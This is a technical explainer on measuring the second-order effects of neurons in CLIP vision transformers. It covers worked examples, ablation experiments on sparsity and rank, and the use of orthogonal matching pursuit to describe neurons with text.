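Suppose an image has only two patches, the joint space has two dimensions, and two heads come after the neuron. The neuron's activations are 0 on the class token, 2 on patch 1 and 1 on patch 2. Head A maps the neuron's output vector to $(1.0,\,0.2)$ in the joint space, and head B maps it to $(-0.5,\,1.0)$.

| | Weight on class token | Weight on patch 1 | Weight on patch 2 | Weighted activation $s$ | Fixed vector $v$ | Contribution $s\,v$ |
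|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.5 | (1.0, 0.2) | (1.5, 0.3) |
| Head B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | (−0.5, 1.0) | (−0.3, 0.6) |

For head A the weighted activation is $0.2\times0+0.7\times2+0.1\times1=1.5$, and for head B it is $0.5\times0+0.1\times2+0.4\times1=0.6$. Adding the two contributions gives

$$\phi=(1.5,\,0.3)+(-0.3,\,0.6)=(1.2,\,0.9).$$

The neuron's direct effect is zero because it depends only on the neuron's activation on the class token, which is 0. In this example, the neuron affects the output only through attention heads that move its contribution from patches to the class token.

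We can compare $\phi$ with a text by taking its inner product with the text's vector. If a class name has the text vector $(0.6,\,0.8)$, the neuron adds $1.2\times0.6+0.9\times0.8=1.44$ to the inner product between the image and that text, before CLIP divides by the vectors' lengths. Head A accounts for 1.14 of this and head B for 0.30.

We can also group the same terms by token. Summed over both heads, patch 1 contributes $(1.3,\,0.48)$ and patch 2 contributes $(-0.1,\,0.42)$. The neuron is active on both patches, but patch 2 slightly lowers the first coordinate because the class token attends to it mostly through head B.

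Now suppose the neuron's activations on the two patches are swapped and the attention weights stay the same. Both weighted activations become 0.9, and the effect becomes $(0.45,\,1.08)$, which points about 30 degrees away from the original because the same two fixed vectors are now mixed in different proportions. The formula therefore allows a neuron to push the output in different directions on different images. With 24 later heads, the effect could lie anywhere in a space of up to 24 dimensions, and finding out how much of that space a neuron uses requires measurements on real images.

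### What "through all later heads" covers

Gandelsman and colleagues describe the second-order effect as a neuron's total contribution "flowing via all the consecutive attention heads". This total is a sum of the contributions through each later head separately. Every term in the formula contains exactly one OV matrix, so no term covers a path through several heads in sequence.

Suppose that head B in the example is in the layer after head A. By the time B reads the class token, A has already added $1.5\,W_A w$ to it, where $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the two OV matrices. Head B gives the class token a weight of 0.5, so it also passes on

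$$0.5\times1.5\;P\,W_B W_A\,w=0.75\,P\,W_B W_A\,w.$$

The second-order effect leaves out this term, which has two OV matrices. Head A writes to both the class token and the patches, and B reads from both, so there are further chains from A to B, which the formula also omits. The result is $(1.2,\,0.9)$ whether the heads are in the same layer or in successive ones.

It is possible to say exactly where these chains end up. The stream that a later head reads is a sum of the initial tokens, the outputs of earlier heads, the outputs of earlier neurons and some learned constants. The direct contribution of all the attention layers therefore splits into

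$$\sum_{l'}P\,\big[\mathrm{MSA}^{l'}\big]_{\text{cls}}=\sum_{l,n}\phi_n^l+X_{\text{tokens}}+X_{\text{heads}}+\text{constants}.$$

Here $X_{\text{tokens}}$ is what the heads take from the initial tokens, and $X_{\text{heads}}$ is what they take from the outputs of earlier heads. The chain from A to B is part of $X_{\text{heads}}$, along with everything else that passes through more than one head. The second-order effects are what the heads take directly from neurons. Unlike ablation effects, they can be added up over neurons and layers without counting anything twice.

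Some networks, such as the convolutional versions of CLIP, have no chains to leave out because their only attention layer is at the very end. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) applies the same sum to the neurons just before that layer, but keeps each head's contribution separate. These neurons' contributions add up to the model's entire output because no other head comes afterwards.

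Here "second-order" refers to the number of steps on a path. In Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2025), *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, it refers to interactions between two inputs. That paper studies which parts of a caption CLIP matches with which parts of an image. A region that shows a dog may raise the similarity score if the caption mentions a dog and lower it otherwise, so no score for the region alone can describe its role. Moeller and colleagues instead score each pair of features, one from the caption and one from the image. Gandelsman and colleagues' measure involves no caption, and with the attention weights fixed it contains no interactions. Doubling a neuron's activations doubles its effect, and the effects of two neurons add up.

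### The same result from a restricted ablation

The second-order effect also equals the change in the output under a particular kind of ablation. First run the image through the unmodified model and record everything. Then take each later head separately, with the inputs it had in that run, and subtract the neuron's vector $e_i$ from each token, but only where the head computes its values. The queries and keys still contain the neuron's signal, so the attention weights stay as they were. The head's output at the class token becomes

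$$\sum_i a_i^{l',h}W_{VO}^{l',h}(z_i-e_i)=\sum_i a_i^{l',h}W_{VO}^{l',h}z_i-\sum_i a_i^{l',h}W_{VO}^{l',h}e_i.$$

Send this change straight to the projection, so that no later head or MLP responds to it, and leave the neuron's direct contribution in place. After doing this for every later head, the output is

$$M_{\text{restricted}}(I)=M_{\text{image}}(I)-\phi_n^l(I).$$

If the intact output in the two-head example were $(3.0,\,2.0)$, the restricted ablation would give $(1.8,\,1.1)$. The difference is $(1.2,\,0.9)$, which matches the formula. The match is exact however large the neuron's activation is, because the altered calculation has no non-linear steps. McGrath and colleagues subtract the intact output from the altered one, so in their notation this ablation has an effect of $-\phi$.

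Ordinary zero ablation also removes the neuron's signal from every other route. Restricting the ablation keeps self-repair out of the measurement, but the measure then can't detect a neuron that works by changing which positions later heads attend to.

The equivalence holds when the neuron's activation is replaced with zero. In their experiments, Gandelsman and colleagues instead use mean-ablation, replacing the computed second-order effect $\phi_n^l(I)$ with its average over about 5,000 images from ImageNet's training set. Putting the neuron's average activation into the formula would give a different result, because the attention weights also vary between images. For example, at one head and one patch position, the activation might be 2 and the attention weight 0.7 on one image, which gives a weighted activation of 1.4. On another image, the activation might be 0 and the weight 0.1, which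 gives 0. Averaging the weighted activations replaces both values with 0.7. Averaging the activations first gives a mean of 1, which produces a weighted activation of only 0.1 on the second image. Averaging the computed effects is easier to interpret because it removes all the variation between images that reaches the output through this route.

### The correction for layer normalisation

So far the derivation has left out layer normalisation. For a token vector $x$ whose entries have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it computes

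$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\gamma*\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta=A*x+B,\qquad A=\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}},\quad B=\beta-\frac{\mu\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}.$$

The vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $*$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function isn't linear, since $\mu$ and $\sigma$ depend on $x$. With both held at their values from the actual run, $A$ and $B$ are fixed for that image, and Gandelsman and colleagues write the neuron's contribution as

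$$\phi_n^l(I)=\sum_{l',h,i}\big(p_i^{l,n}a_i^{l',h}\big)\,P\left(A*W_{VO}^{l',h}\Big(A^{l'}*w^{l,n}+\frac{B^{l'}}{c^{l'}}\Big)+\frac{B}{c}\right).$$

$A^{l'}$ and $B^{l'}$ come from the normalisation before attention layer $l'$, while $A$ and $B$ come from the one before the projection. The constants $c^{l'}$ and $c$ divide each shift equally among the neurons that can contribute to it. Gandelsman and colleagues used this version in all their experiments.

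$A$ and $A^{l'}$ vary with the image, so the expression multiplied by $p_i a_i$ no longer depends on the weights alone. The separation between a varying number and a fixed vector nevertheless survives. The standard deviation of a token vector is a single number, and one can move it out of the vector. Leaving out the shifts and the tiny constant gives

$$\phi_n^l(I)=\sum_{l',h}\left(\sum_i\frac{a_i^{l',h}\,p_i^{l,n}}{\sigma_i^{l'}\,\sigma^{\text{out}}}\right)P\Big(\gamma^{\text{out}}*W_{VO}^{l',h}\big(\gamma^{l'}*w^{l,n}\big)\Big),$$

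where $\sigma_i^{l'}$ is the standard deviation of token $i$ before attention layer $l'$ and $\sigma^{\text{out}}$ is that of the class token before the projection. Each head still sends the neuron's signal in one fixed direction. Normalisation only changes how much of the signal arrives, and a token whose stream vector is widely spread passes on less of it. Suppose that both heads in the example are in the same layer, that patch 1 has a standard deviation of 2 there, and that all the other standard deviations are 1. The weighted activations fall from 1.5 to 0.8 for head A and from 0.6 to 0.5 for head B, and the effect changes from $(1.2,\,0.9)$ to $(0.55,\,0.66)$.

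The shifts don't belong to any particular neuron, so dividing them equally is only a convention. Gandelsman and colleagues point out that most of what the shifts add is constant and drops out of experiments such as mean-ablation. The published formula is a little imprecise because it multiplies each neuron's share of the shift by the neuron's activation, although the shift is present whether or not the neuron fires. The part of the shift that contains $\mu$ also varies between images. This should make little difference in practice, because each share is tiny. In the later layers of the smaller CLIP model, one shift is divided among some 30,000 neurons.

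The restricted ablation avoids the question. If every normalisation keeps its recorded mean and standard deviation, subtracting the neuron's vector removes $A^{l'}*e_i$ but not the shift, so the change in the output matches the version without shifts, up to the tiny constant.

### The procedure

To compute the second-order effects of all neurons in one MLP layer $l$:

1. For each neuron in the layer and each head in the later layers, compute the fixed vector $v^{l',h}=P\big(\gamma^{\text{out}}*W_{VO}^{l',h}(\gamma^{l'}*w^{l,n})\big)$. This needs no images, so do it once.
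2. Run an image through the unmodified encoder. Save the activation of every neuron in layer $l$ on every token, the class token's attention weights in every later head, and the standard deviations that the normalisations use.
3. For each neuron and each later head, compute the weighted activation $s^{l',h}=\frac{1}{\sigma^{\text{out}}}\sum_i a_i^{l',h}\,p_i^{l,n}/\sigma_i^{l'}$.
4. Multiply each weighted activation by its fixed vector and add up the results over heads. This gives $\phi_n^l(I)$.
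5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every image, and average $\phi_n^l(I)$ over the dataset if a later experiment needs the mean.

All the neurons in a layer share the same attention weights, so one matrix multiplication per head can carry out step 3 for the whole layer. Running the restricted ablation on a few neurons and images tests the code, since the two calculations should agree up to rounding error. Gandelsman and colleagues published code that processes one MLP layer at a time and stores the effects. Separate scripts then find each neuron's main direction, run the ablations and search for text descriptions.

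### Number of terms and cost

Most of the published results are for ViT-B-32, the version of CLIP built on the "Base" vision transformer with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and many are for its layer 9. The number of heads after a layer-9 neuron depends on whether the layers are numbered from 0 or from 1. The published formula numbers them from 1 to $L$, the number of layers, but the experiments appear to number them from 0. Gandelsman and colleagues report that attention layers 9 to 11 have the largest direct effects. These should be the last layers of the network, and in a 12-layer model the last layer is 11 only if the first is 0. Their earlier work on CLIP fits this reading, since it labels heads of a 24-layer model up to layer 23.

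On this numbering, attention layers 10 and 11 come after a layer-9 neuron. With 12 heads per layer and 50 tokens, its second-order effect on one image has

$$2\times12\times50=1{,}200$$

terms. (If the numbering started at 1, there would be three later attention layers and 1,800 terms.) A neuron in layer 0 has 6,600 terms, one in layer 10 has 600, and one in layer 11 has none. The chains that the measure leaves out are far more numerous. A signal from a layer-9 neuron can go from any of 50 tokens through a head in layer 10 to any of 50 tokens, and from there through a head in layer 11 to the class token. This makes $12\times12\times50\times50=360{,}000$ two-head chains, although the number of paths doesn't show how much they carry.

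Summing over tokens first reduces the 1,200 terms to 24 weighted activations, one for each later head. Storing these instead of the finished effects also saves space. The joint space of ViT-B-32 has 512 dimensions, so the effects of a layer's 3,072 neurons on 5,000 images take about 31 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The weighted activations take about 1.5 gigabytes, and one can recompute the effects from them when needed.

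The method requires no training. According to Gandelsman and colleagues, its running time is proportional to the number of images and to the time CLIP takes to process one. They ran all their experiments on a single A100 data-centre graphics processor. The longest was the layer-by-layer mean-ablation of ViT-L-14, a larger CLIP model with smaller patches, which took five days on a tenth of ImageNet's validation set. ViT-L-14 has 24 layers, each with 16 heads and 4,096 neurons, and represents an image as 257 tokens. Across all its neurons, the formula has about 4.6 billion terms per image, compared with about 122 million for ViT-B-32.

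Ablating the neurons in one layer of ViT-B-32 one at a time, for 5,000 images, would take about 15 million modified runs, although each could start from the ablated layer. Computing their second-order effects takes only the 5,000 ordinary runs and the multiplications that follow.

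## Checking where the effect is large and how many directions it takes

Before interpreting any neuron, Gandelsman and colleagues used ablations to test which layers of CLIP have large second-order effects, on how many images a neuron's effect is large, and whether its direction is the same across images. In each experiment they replaced some of a layer's second-order effects with something simpler and measured the drop in zero-shot accuracy on the ImageNet validation set. The main experiments used OpenAI's ViT-B-32. The averages used in the ablations were computed from about 5,000 training images.

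### Which layers have large effects

Mean-ablating the second-order effects of every neuron in layer $l$ at once changes the output to

$$M_{\text{ablated}}(I)=M_{\text{image}}(I)-\sum_{n}\big(\phi_n^l(I)-\bar\phi_n^l\big),$$

where $\bar\phi_n^l$ is the neuron's average effect. Later components don't respond, because the replacement happens only in the final sum.

Accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10, just before attention layers 9 to 11, which have the largest direct effects in the model. The formula doesn't guarantee this pattern, because a neuron in layer 2 writes a vector that stays in the residual stream, so the heads in layers 9 to 11 could read it too. When those heads read neurons directly, the information that separates ImageNet classes evidently comes mostly from the MLP layers just before them. Early neurons may still be important through longer chains, in which later neurons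 and heads process their output before it reaches the final representation. The second-order effect leaves out these chains.

This result is about whole layers, so it can't show that single neurons are a useful unit for interpretation. The second-order effects of a layer's neurons add up to the MLP block's entire contribution through the later heads, apart from a constant. Accuracy would fall by the same amount if one divided the block's output among some other set of vectors instead of the 3,072 neurons. The experiments on sparsity and direction are more informative about whether neurons are a useful unit, because their results depend on how one divides the layer.

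Gandelsman and colleagues repeated the experiments with a tenth of the validation set on a ViT-L-14 model trained on LAION, a public collection of images and captions. The largest drop was smaller than in ViT-B-32, and the effects were spread over more layers, though the important neurons again came just before the attention layers with large direct effects. With 24 layers instead of 12, each layer may supply a smaller share of the late heads' input. But the two models were also trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

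### On how many images a neuron matters

To see whether a CLIP neuron has a moderate effect on every image or a large effect on a few, Gandelsman and colleagues measured the norm (length) of its second-order effect on each image. When they mean-ablated each neuron's effect only on the 100 images where its norm was largest, accuracy dropped significantly. Accuracy hardly changed when they kept the large-norm effects and mean-ablated the rest. The same pattern appeared in ViT-L-14, and in layers 8 to 10 of ViT-B-32 on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. They concluded that each neuron has a significant effect on less than 2% of images.

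Each neuron has its own set of images on which its effect is large, so both ablations apply to nearly every image but to different neurons on each one. If every neuron in a layer has a large effect on 2% of images, the average image has large effects from about 61 of the 3,072 neurons. The reverse ablation keeps those 61 effects and replaces the other 3,011 with constants.

Replacing so many effects at once makes this a demanding test, because small effects can add up. Suppose that on some image the 61 large effects each differ from their averages by a vector of length 1, and the 3,011 small ones by a vector of length 0.1. If all the small vectors pointed the same way, their sum would have length 301, while the large ones could reach at most 61. If the vectors in both groups pointed in random directions, the sum would have length about 5.5 for the small ones and 7.8 for the large ones. Since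 accuracy hardly changed, the small effects can't add up to much that the model needs to choose the right class. They may still carry other information, such as colour or setting, that ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure.

The figure of 2% is less informative, because it follows from the chosen cut-off. Gandelsman and colleagues don't specify which set of images the 100 came from. 100 images would be 2% of the roughly 5,000 reference images, which matches the figure they report, but only 0.2% of the 50,000 validation images. In a later application, they count a neuron as active on an image if the norm of its effect is above the 98th percentile, so every neuron is active on 2% of images by definition. They found between 29 and 59 active neurons on their example images, or less than 2% of the layer. Their definition fixes the average at about 61 active neurons per image over the images used to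 set the percentile.

The experiment shows that keeping roughly the largest 2% of each neuron's effects is enough for classification, but not whether a smaller share would do. Keeping 1% might work equally well, or accuracy might start to fall just below 2%. To find the boundary, one would have to repeat the ablation with, say, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 images per neuron and see where accuracy begins to change. Even then, the result would describe only the layer as a whole. A few neurons could matter on a tenth of all images and many others on almost none, and one couldn't tell this from the layer's accuracy.

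The ranking is also slightly flawed because the norm measures an effect's distance from zero, while mean-ablation removes its difference from the neuron's average. For example, if a neuron's average effect is $(3,\,0)$, an image with an effect of $(3.5,\,0)$ ranks above one with an effect of $(1,\,0)$, although ablation changes the first by 0.5 and the second by 2. This matters little if most neurons have an average effect close to zero.

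### Other evidence on a neuron's strongest images

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's importance comes from the images that activate it most, and reached a rather different conclusion. They studied ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet, and treated each of its channels as a neuron. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded the changes in accuracy and in loss (the penalty that training minimises) for every validation image. The impact $I_k(x)$ of neuron $k$ on image $x$ is the average of these two changes, each as a fraction of the model's total, with signs such that a helpful neuron has a positive impact. The share of the impact that comes from the fraction $\beta$ of images with the highest activations is

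$$TI_k(\beta)=\frac{\sum_{x\in\text{top }\beta}|I_k(x)|}{\sum_{x}|I_k(x)|}.$$

If every image were equally important, this share would equal $\beta$. Oikarinen and Weng found the following averages:

| Most activating images | Share of impact, first convolution | Share of impact, last stage | Share of impact, all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (100 images) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
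| 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

Impact is more concentrated in late layers, as one might expect from the CLIP results. But even there, the top 2% of images account for only 13.6% of the impact.

These numbers are compatible with the experiment on CLIP because the two studies add up effects differently. Oikarinen and Weng take absolute values, so small helpful and harmful changes can't cancel. Suppose a neuron has an effect of 0.1 on each of two images, 0.02 on 49 others and −0.02 on another 49. The first two images account for 9% of the total impact, even though the effects on the other 98 sum to zero. In the CLIP experiment, the small effects of thousands of neurons can cancel on the same image, and any remainder counts only if it changes the predicted class. Oikarinen and Weng also ranked images by activation instead of by effect. If the two rankings differ,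 the images with the highest activations will account for less of the impact than the images with the largest effects.

The safest reading is that a CLIP neuron has its largest effects on a small share of images and that these effects are enough for classification. Describing the neuron completely may also require looking at other images. Oikarinen and Weng found a ResNet-50 neuron that activates strongly on images related to snow and skiing and less strongly on dog-like animals, so someone who looked only at the images with the highest activations would miss the animals.

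### Fitting one direction to a neuron

To describe a neuron in words, it helps to have a single vector that stands for its second-order effects on all images. Gandelsman and colleagues approximate the effect as

$$\phi_n^l(I)\approx x_n^l(I)\,r_n^l+b_n^l,$$

where $r_n^l$ is a fixed direction in the joint space, $x_n^l(I)$ is a number that depends on the image, and $b_n^l$ is the neuron's average effect over the reference images. They call this property "approximately rank 1", since only one direction varies. To find the neuron direction $r_n^l$, they collect the neuron's largest effects from the reference images and compute their first principal component, the direction along which the vectors vary most.

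Anyone who implements this has to settle two details. The paper defines $x_n^l(I)$ as the norm of the projection of $\phi_n^l(I)$ onto $r_n^l$. Taken literally, this counts the average twice, since $b_n^l$ is already in the formula, and it loses the sign when an effect points away from $r_n^l$. A version without these problems is

$$x_n^l(I)=\big\langle \phi_n^l(I)-b_n^l,\;r_n^l\big\rangle,$$

with $r_n^l$ scaled to length 1. The other detail is what to subtract before computing the principal component. Suppose a neuron's largest effects are $(5,\,-0.1)$, $(5,\,0)$ and $(5,\,0.1)$, and its average over all the reference images is close to zero. If one subtracts the mean of the three large effects, as a standard routine would, the first component is $(0,\,1)$, which misses almost everything the neuron does. Subtracting the average over all the reference images gives $(1,\,0)$, as it should.

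To test the approximation, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the second-order effect of every neuron in a layer with its one-direction version on every validation image. Accuracy fell by a negligible amount for each layer. They found the same in ViT-L-14 and on ImageNet-R.

Keeping only $b_n^l$, without the varying term, is the same as mean-ablation, which leaves an accuracy of 29.6% at layer 9. Adding one direction per neuron brings accuracy back almost to that of the intact model. A random direction would not do this, because in a 512-dimensional space it captures on average only 0.2% of a vector's squared length.

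However, the test mainly covers images where the neuron has a large effect. The direction comes from the largest effects, and the sparsity experiment showed that the smaller ones hardly influence accuracy. If a neuron's weaker effects had a quite different direction, as the snow-and-dog neuron's might, the approximation would lose them and accuracy would probably stay the same. The test also computes each coefficient from the real effect on that image, so it shows that one direction is enough to approximate the effect, but not that the direction alone is enough to predict it.

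### Why one direction works fairly well

The formula for the second-order effect already makes a small number of directions likely. Apart from small shared shifts from layer normalisation, a layer-9 neuron's effects can span at most 24 of the 512 dimensions, one for each later head. The heads' weighted activations also tend to rise and fall together, because they all depend on the same neuron. If the neuron's activation doubles on every patch while the attention weights stay the same, all 24 weighted activations double, and the effect grows without changing direction. The direction changes only when the weighted activations change relative to one another, for example when the neuron fires on a patch that some heads attend to and others don't.

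In the earlier example with two heads, swapping the neuron's activations on the two patches changed its effect from $(1.2,\,0.9)$ to $(0.45,\,1.08)$. If the neuron's average effect over all images is near zero, the best single direction is about $(0.67,\,0.74)$, which captures 94% of the combined squared length of the two effects. Real neurons can vary more than this, and Bu and Gandelsman found that one direction is not enough for neurons in convolutional versions of CLIP.

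### How 48.2% of the variance can be enough

In layer 9 of ViT-B-32, the first principal component explains 48.2% of the variance in a neuron's second-order effect, compared with 4.2% if the variance were spread evenly over 24 directions. More than half of the variance remains unexplained, which seems hard to reconcile with the negligible loss of accuracy.

Much of the explanation is probably that errors from different neurons cancel. Suppose 25 neurons each push an image's representation by a length of 1 in the same direction, which the approximation keeps. If the approximation explains 48.2% of each neuron's variance, the part it drops has a length of about 1.04. The kept parts add up to 25. If the dropped parts point in random directions, they add up to only about 5.2, so the approximation captures 96% of the squared length of the total, compared with less than half for each neuron. Spread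 over 512 dimensions, an error of 5.2 amounts to about 0.23 along any one class direction. Real neurons don't all push the same way, so the cancellation will be less favourable than in this example.

Errors too small to change the predicted class also don't affect accuracy, so the experiment shows only that the approximation preserves the layer's contribution to the choice of class. It is much weaker evidence that the direction fully describes any one neuron.

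A single percentage also doesn't show how the remaining variance is distributed. The first component would explain 50% if a neuron's effects were divided equally between two perpendicular directions, but it could also explain 50% if there were one strong direction and many weak ones. Describing the neuron by one direction would leave out an equally strong second direction in the first case, but only the weak ones in the second. The share explained by the second component would help tell these cases apart.

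The percentage also depends on how one defines explained variance, and researchers use different definitions, as StefanHex points out in an online discussion. One can add up the explained and total variation over all images and then divide, or divide for each image and then average. Suppose an effect has a squared length of 100 on one image, of which the approximation explains 90, and a squared length of 1 on another, of which it explains 0.1. The first method gives 89% and the second gives 50%. Most of a neuron's effects are small, so the second method would give a lot of weight to images that hardly influence accuracy. Gandelsman and colleagues don't state which method produced the 48.2%, or whether it covers all the reference images or only those with the largest effects.

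### The comparison with ablation in layer 9

Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated layer 9 of ViT-B-32 in two ways to see whether the second-order effect has advantages over ordinary ablation. In one, they replaced the neurons' activations, and in the other, they replaced only the neurons' second-order effects.

| Effect | Accuracy after mean-ablating layer 9 | Variance explained by the first component |
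|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect | 52.3% | 11.0% |
| Second-order effect | 29.6% | 48.2% |

Accuracy under the two interventions differs by 22.7 percentage points, but the comparison doesn't list the intact model's accuracy, so we can't tell how much either intervention lowers it.

Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the gap to self-repair. As noted earlier, redundancy within layer 9 can't explain it. Copies of the same information in other layers can't explain it either if those layers behave as before, because both interventions then leave the copies in place. The main difference between the interventions is that later components can respond to the ablation but not to a change in the final sum. Self-repair is one possible response, and evidence from language models makes it plausible.

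Some of the gap could arise simply because the two interventions remove different amounts of signal, even along the route through later heads. In the earlier example of a neuron with weighted activations of 1.4 and 0 on two images, averaging the activations first changes these to 0.7 and 0.1, so 43% of the original difference between the images remains. Averaging the computed effects removes all of it. Ablation could therefore reduce accuracy by less than the restricted replacement does, even if nothing downstream responded. To measure this, one could put the mean activations into the second-order formula, keep the recorded attention weights, and see how far accuracy falls.

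One can also test for self-repair more directly. Let $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{second}}$ be the changes in the layer's direct and second-order contributions when one replaces its activations with their means and holds everything else fixed. The rest of the change in the output is

$$R(I)=M_{\text{after}}(I)-M_{\text{image}}(I)-\Delta_{\text{direct}}(I)-\Delta_{\text{second}}(I),$$

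where $M_{\text{after}}$ is the output of the ablated model. If later components repair the damage, $R$ should point against $\Delta_{\text{second}}$, at least in the directions that separate the classes. If they merely lose input that they needed, it should tend to point the same way or somewhere unrelated. Only two attention blocks and two MLP blocks follow the neurons of layer 9, so a researcher could also freeze each block in turn and find out which of them accounts for the difference.

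### Whether a larger drop means a better measure

Even if self-repair explains the whole gap, 29.6% may not reflect the layer's role better than 52.3%. Suppose layer 9 adds 1.0 to the score of "boat" through later heads, later neurons respond to the same signal by subtracting 0.7, and the rest of the network adds 0.5. The highest-scoring alternative has a score of 0.4.

| Intervention | Score of "boat" | Predicted class |
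|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 + 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.8 | Boat |
| Ordinary ablation | 0.5 | Boat |
| Removing only the second-order effect | 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 | Rival |

Ordinary ablation removes both the signal and the later neurons' reaction to it. The restricted removal takes away only the signal, which produces a score that neither the intact nor the ablated model would give. The later neurons' reaction is erasure, a form of self-repair. The layer's net contribution was only 0.3, and the model classifies the image correctly without the layer, so the larger drop in accuracy overstates how much the model needs it in this case. If a backup component had instead switched on only after the ablation, the restricted removal would describe the intact model better. The two accuracy figures aren't enough to tell which of these happens in CLIP.

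The variance figures have a similar limitation. A layer-9 neuron's second-order effects can span at most about 24 dimensions, while its ablation effects pass through non-linear layers and can span all 512. So we would expect a single component to explain less of the ablation effect whether or not later layers compensate for the ablation.

The share of variance that one component explains can rise just because a measure leaves out more routes. A neuron's contribution through one attention head always lies along one direction, so a single component explains all of it. A single component also explains all of the neuron's direct effect, which barely varies in CLIP and reveals little about the neuron. The higher share for second-order effects is useful because it makes a short description possible, but it is not evidence that the description will cover everything the neuron does.

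## Describing a neuron in words and testing the description

In ViT-B-32, a neuron direction is a list of 512 numbers. It lies in the joint image-text space, so a researcher can compare it with the vector of any text and describe the neuron by the texts that come closest. But a simple ranking by similarity tends to repeat itself. If "yacht" comes first, "boat" and "sailing" will probably follow, and the list may leave out something quite different that the neuron also writes toward. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore approximate the direction $r$ by a weighted sum of a few texts:

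$$\hat r=\gamma_1\,M_{\text{text}}(t_1)+\gamma_2\,M_{\text{text}}(t_2)+\dots+\gamma_M\,M_{\text{text}}(t_M)$$

Here $t_1,\dots,t_M$ are the texts in a large pool, and all but $m$ of the weights $\gamma_j$ are zero. The experiments used values of $m$ from 4 to 128.

Of the three pools, one contains the 10,000 most common English words and another contains the 30,000 most common. For the third, the researchers asked ChatGPT for 40 visual characteristics of each ImageNet class, which gave about 28,000 different image descriptions, such as "Photo with a lime garnish".

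### Matching pursuit

To find the best four texts in a pool of 30,000 by trying every combination, one would need about $3\times10^{16}$ trials. Gandelsman and colleagues use orthogonal matching pursuit, an algorithm from 1993 that picks one text at a time:

1. Start with the neuron direction as the remainder.
2. Compute the inner product of the remainder with every text vector, and pick the text for which it is furthest from zero, whether positive or negative.
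3. Refit the weights of all the texts picked so far, so that their weighted sum comes as close as possible to the neuron direction.
4. Subtract this sum from the neuron direction to get the new remainder, and return to step 2 until there are $m$ texts.

Suppose the direction is $(5,\,2,\,-0.5)$ and the pool has four texts: "yacht" $(1,\,0,\,0)$, "boat" $(0.96,\,0,\,0.28)$, "cabriolet" $(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$ and "forest" $(0,\,0,\,1)$. The table shows the inner product of each text with the remainder.

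| Round | Remainder | yacht | boat | cabriolet | forest | Weights after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 2, −0.5) | 5 | 4.66 | 4.6 | −0.5 | yacht 5 |
| 2 | (0, 2, −0.5) | 0 | −0.14 | 1.6 | −0.5 | yacht 3.5, cabriolet 2.5 |
| 3 | (0, 0, −0.5) | 0 | −0.14 | 0 | −0.5 | yacht 3.5, cabriolet 2.5, forest −0.5 |

"Boat" is the second most similar text to the direction, but the algorithm never picks it because "yacht" already accounts for almost everything that "boat" could explain. The weight of "yacht" falls from 5 to 3.5 in the second round because the vector for "cabriolet" points partly in the same direction as the vector for "yacht". After each refit, the remainder is perpendicular to the vectors of all the texts picked so far, which is why the algorithm is called orthogonal and never picks the same text twice.

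The algorithm doesn't always find the best set of texts, since it keeps an early pick even if later ones make it unnecessary. SpLiCE, which describes CLIP's representation of a whole image, penalises large weights instead of fixing the number of texts. It minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values, which drives most weights to zero (*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, 2025).

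### Neuron #2914 and other examples

Gandelsman and colleagues list the top four texts from two pools for eight neurons in layer 9 of ViT-B-32. Here are four of the neurons, with a minus sign after each text that has a negative weight and the image descriptions shortened:

| Neuron | Common words | Image descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| #2914 | motorhome, yacht, cirrus, cabriolet | stretch limousine; pinstripe suit; celebrity endorsing a brand; Bullmastiff's neck folds |
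| #2137 | refreshments, gelatin, sour, cosmopolitan | lime garnish; candies in glass containers; lifeboat equipment (−); melting popsicle |
| #600 | tents, svalbard, miles, mountainous (−) | wiry, weather-resistant coat; sleeping bag; camper towing bicycles; Border Terrier jumping |
| #974 | runners, races, dolphin (−), expiration | race (−); running dog (−); fishing competition (−); hammerhead shark |

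Neuron #2914 has its largest second-order effects on images of cars and boats, and words for both appear in its description. Gandelsman and colleagues give it as an example of a polysemantic neuron, one that corresponds to several concepts. The example is debatable because a limousine, a yacht, a cabriolet, a pinstripe suit and a celebrity endorsement could all belong to a single concept of luxury. Someone could test this reading by checking whether the neuron also has large effects on images of jewellery and smaller effects on images of rowing boats and old vans. Neuron #600 is a clearer case, since camping equipment and wire-haired terriers have little in common.

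A single word can be hard to interpret. "Cirrus" is a type of cloud, but it is also an aircraft maker and a Chrysler car, and either would fit better with a motorhome and a yacht. For #2137, the "lime garnish" in the other list suggests that "cosmopolitan" refers to the cocktail.

A set of unrelated texts doesn't prove that a neuron is polysemantic, because matching pursuit returns $m$ texts for any direction, even a random one, and favours texts that differ from those it has already picked. The images are better evidence because they come from the neuron's effects, not from the search for texts. Some of the 50 images with the largest effects also show concepts that are missing from the top four descriptions.

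### What a negative weight means

A negative weight may look like evidence that the neuron pushes the output away from a concept, but this isn't always true. Suppose a neuron's direction is $(1,\,0)$, which stands for snow, and the pool contains only "ski resort" $(0.8,\,0.6)$ and "hotel" $(0,\,1)$. Matching pursuit gives

$$(1,\,0)=1.25\times(0.8,\,0.6)-0.75\times(0,\,1).$$

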